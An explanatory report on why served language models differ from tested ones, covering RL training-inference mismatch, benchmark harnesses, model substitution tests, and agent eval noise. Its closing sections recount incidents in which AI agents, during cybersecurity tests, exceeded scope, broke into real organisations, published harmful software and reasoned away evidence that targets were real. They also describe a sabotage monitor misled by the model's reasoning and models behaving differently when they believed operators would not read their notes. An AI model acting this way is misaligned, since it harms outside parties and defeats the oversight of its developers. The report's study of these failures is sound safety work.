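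Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe another cause, unrelated to rounding. To save time, many systems let the inference engine keep generating text with old weights while the trainer continues updating the model. This *policy lag* is a form of drift that compounds, because a biased update moves the trainer further from the old weights, which biases the next update more. The numerical difference, by contrast, stayed about the same size in their runs.

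Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found that the mismatch increased before every collapse, and they suggest using it as an early warning. Ma and colleagues observed the same. These findings may not conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who trained for only 40 steps and deliberately measured runs that had not collapsed.

Li and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model on number puzzles to find out which correction suits which cause of mismatch. In one set of runs, the inference engine used 8-bit numbers, which makes rounding errors larger. In the other, the engine kept its original weights throughout training. They also tested *score centering*, which removes the part of the update that would average out to zero if the engines gave the same results. Without any mismatch, training raised accuracy on new puzzles from 8.2% to 46.5%.

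| Correction | 8-bit inference engine | Inference engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering alone fully corrected for the coarse rounding but worked poorly for old weights. A team that does not know which problem dominates could therefore choose the wrong correction. The model and the task were small, though, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

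### Disagreements about the cure

Researchers who prefer to correct the update afterwards disagree about how to do it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirms that correcting with exact ratios is too noisy. On one mixture-of-experts model, exact correction for each token made the paper's upper bound on the noise more than 20 times larger than with no correction.

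They also object to a fixed cap, because the ratio depends on how confident the model is as well as on how much the engines differ. If p is the trainer's probability for the token and the odds against it are e^ε times as high in the inference engine as in the trainer, then

ρ = p + (1 − p)e^ε

Suppose these odds are twice as high, so that e^ε = 2. The ratio is then 1.9 for a token with p = 0.1, but only 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99. A cap of 1.5 would cut the first ratio but not the second, although the odds differ by the same factor in both cases. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant that the engineer chooses, so the cap tightens as p rises. This cap gave the best average score on three mixture-of-experts models.

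Researchers still disagree about whether any such correction is enough. In Qi and colleagues' tests, per-token truncation delayed collapse but did not prevent it. In the VeXact experiments, combining per-token truncation with a rule that discards whole responses with too much mismatch came close to the result with exact agreement. But a team without an exact engine for comparison has to set the thresholds largely by trial and error, and discarding responses loses useful data.

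Qi and colleagues' more basic objection is that importance ratios do not make training optimise the model for the inference engine, which is what users get. In the notation used at the start of this report, a corrected trainer maximises J(π; c_train), where c_train is the training engine, and the weights that are best there may not be best in the inference engine. As evidence, they cite a competition test on which the stable BF16 method scored 34% and FP16 scored 39%. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the BF16 method also learned more slowly and from noisier updates.

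For now, corrections are easier to adopt than exact engines. Within weeks of Yao and colleagues' post, several open training libraries had added truncated importance sampling. One of them, verl, now separately tracks the model that generated the responses, the model used to limit the size of each update, and the model being trained. This lets it handle numerical differences and old weights together.

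Libraries also help engineers to see the problem before they choose a remedy. The documentation page swift's *training inference mismatch* describes a setting that records the mismatch without correcting it. One of the recorded quantities is the effective sample size, the share of the samples that really contribute after weighting:

ESS = 1 / E[(w/E[w])²]

Here w is a sample's weight and E is an average. In the example with responses A and B, the exact ratios give an effective sample size of 0.55, so a little under half of the data is effectively wasted. Li and colleagues give the inference engine the latest model weights whenever the effective sample size, calculated for the policy lag, falls below one half.

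Most of these experiments used maths problems and models with about 30 billion parameters or fewer, so they do not show which remedy is best for the largest models. Exact agreement is the most complete solution if a team can accept slower kernels, but it covers only the engine that generated the training responses. A company may serve the finished model on other hardware or at lower numerical precision, and faults in serving have reached users.

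## Language models tested in one configuration and served in another

Customers choose a language model by name and usually access it through an API, which lets their software send text and receive answers. The name refers mainly to the weights, the numbers that training produced. Whoever runs the servers chooses the rest of the configuration and can change it without changing the name. A model's test scores may therefore come from a different configuration than the one customers use.

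### The parts of a served model

| Part | What can differ under the same name | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer tunes a special version for a test, or a host substitutes a cheaper model | Different style, knowledge or skill |
| Numerical precision | The host stores the weights in fewer bits (quantisation) | Rounding errors change some words, and the changes can add up in long answers |
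| Prompt template | The software that marks where each speaker's turn begins leaves out a marker | The model continues the conversation as plain text instead of answering |
| System prompt | The host adds its own standing instructions | Different tone, length or refusals |
| Sampling settings | The host changes the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, or excludes unlikely words | More uniform or more erratic answers |
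| Tools | The model can or cannot search the web or run code | It succeeds at tasks that it would otherwise fail |
| Context management | The software cuts off or summarises the start of a long conversation | The model loses or keeps its earlier plans |
| Safeguards | Filters block some requests and answers | The product refuses what the bare model would do |
| Serving hardware and software | The host uses other chips, compilers or routing rules | Some answers come out damaged |

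Hosts often leave these choices undocumented. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting substituted models, classified 36 endpoints, each being one host's service for one of two models with publicly available weights. Ten served 4-bit weights, had a documented system prompt added by the host, or ignored the temperature the customer requested.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

On the website LMArena, people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the site, in a post that Willison quotes. People who downloaded Maverick received a different version. LMArena then tested that version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain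 Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which this version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The style probably won votes, but nobody has measured how much it contributed to the rating.

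LMArena tightened its policies and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The rating of 1417 was a valid measurement of the customised model, but Meta did not mention that this result did not apply to the version the public could download.

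### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chips and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August 2025, users began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in its serving systems.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
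| Routing software sent requests to servers set up for much longer conversations | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting made unsuitable words likely, such as Thai words in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; removed between 4 and 12 September | Not published |

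The routing fault worsened on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 50 has a one in three chance of being affected. In practice the errors were more concentrated, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

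The compiler fault began with a rounding mismatch like those that disturb reinforcement learning. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit, so two parts of the program could identify different words as the most probable. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. The following August they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words. That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools, because the tools changed the system's configuration.

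Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged word might not change a test result. The evaluations were noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred.

Rare faults are also hard to detect from an average score. Suppose that a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary noise. At 16%, it falls by 3.2 points. The published shares of misrouted requests are Anthropic's own figures. If all of an evaluation's requests go to servers without the fault, its score doesn't drop at all. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised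 to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

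With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The comparison is cleaner within a row:

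| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness changed the score by more than 35 points at every effort level. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered, and every run cost less than the matching run in the Standard harness.

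OpenAI had made its case in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the output to a sixth. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so it regards a test that includes them as the better guide to real use.

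ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed. It now publishes both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains what each harness does.

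OpenAI is right about people who use ChatGPT or Codex, because their setup is closer to the Provider Adapter. A developer whose software discards the reasoning between requests has a setup closer to the Standard harness and should expect worse performance. ARC Prize tests every model through the same interface, but this affects some models more than others, because a model that learned with its earlier reasoning available performs worse by a larger margin when the harness deletes it.

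Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look larger than it was. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%, and many reports compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

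ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and execute code. Astra built maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize considers those results the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them with the results of its human tests, in which people had no such help.

### The same weights at different hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any host can offer them. The company also released a check for tool calling, a skill that agents depend on. A tool call is structured text that names a program and its inputs, and it fails if the format is wrong. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check sends a fixed set of requests to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API.

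An engineer tried the 4,000 requests on vLLM, the open-source inference engine. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the results:

| | Moonshot's API | vLLM at first | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed the format check | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The post's text gives slightly different figures for the last column, 316 failures and 971 valid calls.

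Most of the missing calls occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. The template added this marker only when an option told it to. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the options that the template's code declared by name, so it silently dropped this one. The engineer found the cause by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it in directly, which eliminated most of the failures.

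A second fault affected conversations in which an earlier message had no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. The third fault involved tool calls, which Kimi is meant to label in the form "functions.search:2". When the history contained labels from another system, Kimi sometimes copied their format and wrote "search:2", which vLLM's parser could not parse, so it discarded the call. Moonshot's API avoids the problem by renaming old labels before passing them to the model.

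After the repairs, many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that were not in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the names of tools in the request. The perfect record on Moonshot's API is therefore partly due to the Enforcer and the renaming step, which a host does not get by loading the same weights.

In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI later blamed wrong sampling settings for a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in the model's reasoning mode. The company also observed widespread differences between other hosts and its own API, and extended the check to six parts. One part checks that a host respects the settings. Another uses competition mathematics with very long answers, because errors from quantisation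 or faulty memory handling may not show up in short ones. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

Each check is useful because it points to a likely fault. But Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it tests, and it uses its own API as the standard for tool calls. After the repairs, vLLM's decisions about when to call a tool agreed with the official API's at an F1 score of 84%. This score combines the share of vLLM's calls that matched the official API with the share of the official calls that vLLM also made. Some of the disagreements may be reasonable choices rather than faults.

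### Testing whether two services run the same model

A customer who suspects a substitution can compare the text of many answers. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test for models whose weights are public. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures how similar they are. With P for the trusted copy, Q for the API and k for the similarity of two answers, the test estimates

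D = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy gives each answer half the time, while the API gives the first one 90% of the time. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.5, two from the API with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. So D = 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the two sources had the same probabilities, D would be 0.

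Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. They compared the trusted copy with itself many times to decide whether D was too large to be due to chance. With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each, and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions. It was much less able to tell 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

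They then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, each for less than a dollar, and 11 failed. These tests used a stricter 1% significance level, so chance is unlikely to explain more than one or two of the failures. One author co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed; the paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the work before publication. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models. The answers that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from those of the official service.

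A dishonest host can try to evade such a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosts that replace only a random part of the answers, or that recognise a benchmark and send its questions to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore used prompts that look like ordinary traffic and sent each one only once. They scored each answer by how predictable it was to the trusted copy, and ranked it among many answers from that copy. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so too many answers near one end indicates that they differ. In their experiments, at a 5% significance level and with the same number of API requests, this test detected more substitutions than the 2024 test.

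Both methods compare the API with one exact configuration, and honest hosts vary. *API-TAIL* tries to allow for this. For each answer of L tokens, it calculates

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²), summed over t = 1 to L

Here s_t measures how unlikely token t is under the claimed model, and H_t and σ_t² are the expected value and variance of s_t at that point. A different temperature or system prompt shifts the z values of nearly all answers together, so the test first sets the temperature so that the z values sum to about zero. Answers from another model tend to remain outliers after this adjustment. The test counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a limit derived from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

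| Test | Requests to the API | False alarms | What it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 5% | All answers from an altered model: median power 77.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One per prompt | 5% | More than the 2024 test with the same number of requests |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | At most 6.9% at any of 26 honest endpoints | One answer in ten from another model: median power 99% |

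Power varied widely around the median. With 10% of answers replaced, it was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, but zero when one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B stood in for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. Even with 25% of answers replaced, the test detected that deployment only 7% of the time. It detected another host's deployment of Qwen3.6-27B 69% of the time with 10% replaced, so detection also depends on the substitute's configuration.

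The two older tests had zero power in the paper's main comparison. But the company that developed the new test reported that result, after adapting the older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, which they were not built to do. A customer checking whether a host is cheating needs that tolerance. Someone who wants to know whether last month's test results still apply may prefer a test that flags a new system prompt, because the prompt can change behaviour even if the weights are genuine.

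None of these tests can show that a service is sound. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's early routing error did, a batch of 200 test requests would miss it about one time in five. A failed test does not show what caused the difference or whether the answers are worse. When a model's weights are secret, outside customers have no trusted copy to test against, so they can only compare the API's answers with those of the official service or with the API's own earlier answers.

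### How computing resources change a score

Testers of AI agents also have to control the configuration of the computer on which the agent works. In Terminal-Bench, an agent solves programming tasks in a container, an isolated environment with its own limits on memory and processing. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits and kept the model, harness and tasks the same.

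With the recommended resources as a strict limit, 5.8% of tasks failed from infrastructure errors, often because a brief peak in memory use ended the run. Tripling the limit cut these errors to 2.1% but did not change the score significantly, since most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors to 0.5% and raised the score by almost four more points, for a total gain of six points over the strict limit.

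The last part of the gain came from solutions that need a lot of memory. In one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before these models have written any code. Other models program the mathematics themselves and don't need the packages. The limit therefore affects which model looks better, and a score measured without one may overstate how well a model would do on a customer's small machine.

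The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the configurations match.

Scores also vary between runs when the setup stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A difference of two or three points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even on identical machines.

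Benchmark maintainers have begun to treat the configuration as part of the result. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset its time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and it gives agents eight hours per task. Everyone must now rerun the test when the first part of the version number changes. Agent software also affects scores, so Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists them for each combination of model and agent.

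### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Some differences between the tested model and the product are deliberate. A developer who wants to know what a model might do if its filters fail or somebody gets around them has to test it without them. A test with the filters on would not separate what the model tends to do from how much of it the filters stop.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The incident prompted a test in which OpenAI gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in production, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time, but it is unclear from the announcement whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If it had them, the two figures would not be comparable.

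The 48% is not a forecast for the product. If p is the rate without safeguards and the safeguards stop a share s of these actions, the rate in the product is

p(1 − s)

With p = 0.48 and s = 0.9, the product would still overstep in 4.8% of such tasks, and would have a 63% chance of overstepping at least once in 20 of them. The developer needs a separate test with the safeguards on to measure s, and the result will apply only to those safeguards. Customers' ordinary tasks may be easier than the test's, which would make overstepping rarer. Even zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

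A test with the safeguards switched off can still underestimate what a model can do, because the released product may give the model better memory or more computing resources. Both raised scores in the experiments above. If a developer had tested GPT-5.6 Sol for a dangerous skill with a harness that discarded its reasoning, the result could have been far below what the same weights can do in Codex. A test meant to find the upper limit of a model's abilities therefore needs to switch off the safeguards and give the model memory, computing resources and other aids at least as good as those in the product.

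## AI models told that a live network was a simulation (Anthropic, 2026)

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. In most of the earlier cases, people or programs learned in a training or test environment and then met different conditions in the system in use. In this case, the models mistook real systems for part of the test environment.

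### The tests and the open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which are commonly used to train and assess security specialists. The tester hides secret information, the flag, on another machine, and the participant has to break in and retrieve it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the exercises ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests.

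The prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, so only the network's configuration could keep the models away from outside systems. The machines could reach the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew they had this access. Anthropic does not explain what each company had assumed.

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed anything.

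At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six. This matters because Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A transcript is the record of a run, including the model's written reasoning, its actions and the results.

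The July review was also incomplete. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts the review had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The company found no other cases as severe. The total is now four incidents and seven runs, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Irregular had built all four exercises.

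### Three responses to signs of a real target

The three models in the July disclosure all met evidence that their targets were real, and they responded differently.

| Model | What it did | Response to the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a company's systems, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
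| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Suspected that the internet was real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

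Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name nearly matched a real company's. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the network was simulated. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene. When automatic scanners installed its software, it described them as scripted actors. The software was available for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that deliberately install new software to check it.

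After 24 hours, the environment switched off the machine that the internal research model was meant to target. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. Much later, the model noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic noted that only its newest model had stopped, and said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better. It also warned that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of them ran only once.

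Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run many times from the point where the model had noticed the company's name, letting it take up to ten more actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions brought a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping within 20 stretches. If it repeated the same reasoning each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

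### Whether the models believed it

Anthropic's July account relied on what the models had written in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then, it had run experiments that did not depend on the models' explanations.

In one test, staff showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation in 72%, and had ignored whether they were real in 27%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of its task. The internal model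 showed a smaller gap, with 66% identified as real by fresh copies and 31% during the period when it was considering whether the systems were real.

In another experiment, Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software and made the preceding results look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

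Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, that share had fallen close to zero, although the evidence that the network was real had grown. The model acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.

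Tools meant to read a model's internal state provided weaker evidence. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of those, one tool gave a description suggesting the surroundings were real. This tool can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Two features of these experiments limit how far the percentages can be trusted. Other language models graded most of the answers, so differences between two conditions are more reliable than any single rate. The replays also begin partway through a run, and a model may keep misbehaving because the transcript already contains bad behaviour.

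Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning's repeated references to a simulation apparently led the monitor to treat the actions as simulated too.

### A fault in the harness or in the model

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend. In the same post, Anthropic admitted that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment. By September, the company had named two alignment faults: biased reasoning, which favours conclusions that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

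One strength of the operational explanation is that no organisation would have been broken into if the network had been sealed, however badly the models behaved. Anthropic still held in September that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents.

Outside critics also focused on the people who ran the tests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security specialists would see the lapse as "sloppy" and that an ordinary security company might be sued for it (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Jake Moore of the security company ESET called it "a clear design fault" because the models could reach the outside world only if people gave them the means (ITPro, *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*). Both were reacting to the July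 account, before Anthropic published its experiments.

The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why they continued after seeing evidence that the companies were real. The false statement about internet access doesn't fully explain that either. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. That was a different exercise, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a correct configuration would not have been enough to make Mythos 5 behave well.

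Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that were impossible to complete, and rewarded the model only for accepting that it couldn't complete them. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, which employees found more usable. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, graders scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. A version trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

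Anthropic has an interest in how people classify the incidents, since a badly configured network sounds easier to fix than a model's character. But in September it revised its account to one that is less flattering and fits the evidence better. The open connection let the models reach outsiders, and the models' conduct determined what happened to those outsiders.

Most of that evidence still comes from Anthropic. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, according to the July post. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation of at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. METR appears not to have published its findings by early November 2026, though it had published other work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's August risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment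 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. A METR report of 5 November covers Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its research and is separate from the investigation (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

### Stating a limit as a fact

The sentence "You do not have internet access" describes the environment. If the description is wrong, it gives the model a reason to dismiss accurate evidence and doesn't tell it what to do if it finds a connection. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains clear even if the network is misconfigured. In its August post, Anthropic asked testing partners to write limits as instructions like this and to state which targets and actions are in scope.

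Replays of the Opus 4.7 incident support this advice. Anthropic added different pieces of information to the transcript and measured how often the model still acted on the real company's system:

| Information added | Share of replays in which the model acted on the system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
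| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference. The model had assumed that it had permission, and when Anthropic asked whether it did, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had none.

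However, an instruction given at the start of a long run may become less effective as the run continues. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier, and the original run had 1,881 actions. The reminder came when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, whereas an instruction at the start might keep it from forming one. But in simulated exercises Anthropic built later, models sometimes reinterpreted an explicit prohibition, for instance by arguing that publishing software to a library was not really an attack on the library.

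Two of the incidents began when the exercise became impossible. The internal model's target disappeared because of the 24-hour limit, and the early version of Opus 4.6 in the January incident accidentally cut off its own target. Opus 4.6 then tried eight times to end the exercise, but another configuration error made the command fail, and the model eventually broke into an unrelated party's machine. Anthropic replayed the internal model's incident from the point where its target disappeared, this time giving it permission to quit and a command for doing so, and it quit within four turns in every replay. A working way to quit might therefore have prevented the internal model's incident, even with the false prompt and the open connection.

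### When a model recognises a test

METR (2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system detecting that it is in an evaluation. The models in these incidents were right that they were in one. Their mistake, or in Opus 4.7's case an unexamined assumption, was about which systems were part of the evaluation.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, and so look safer than it is. Testers usually worry about this, and Anthropic expects it to make its own audits harder as models improve. But the model may also behave worse if it concludes that its actions can't hurt anyone, as reactor operators do when they grow careless in a simulator.

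Anthropic found signs of such carelessness when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Another language model simulated the environment, and the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

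In all the harmful runs, the models wrote that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people and companies for bots or actors. Since everything in the test was simulated, the models were right that something was fake, which makes the results hard to interpret.

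Let q be the share of runs in which a model judges its surroundings to be fake, and h the share of those runs in which it then does harm. If it does harm only when it makes this judgement, its overall rate of harm is

q × h

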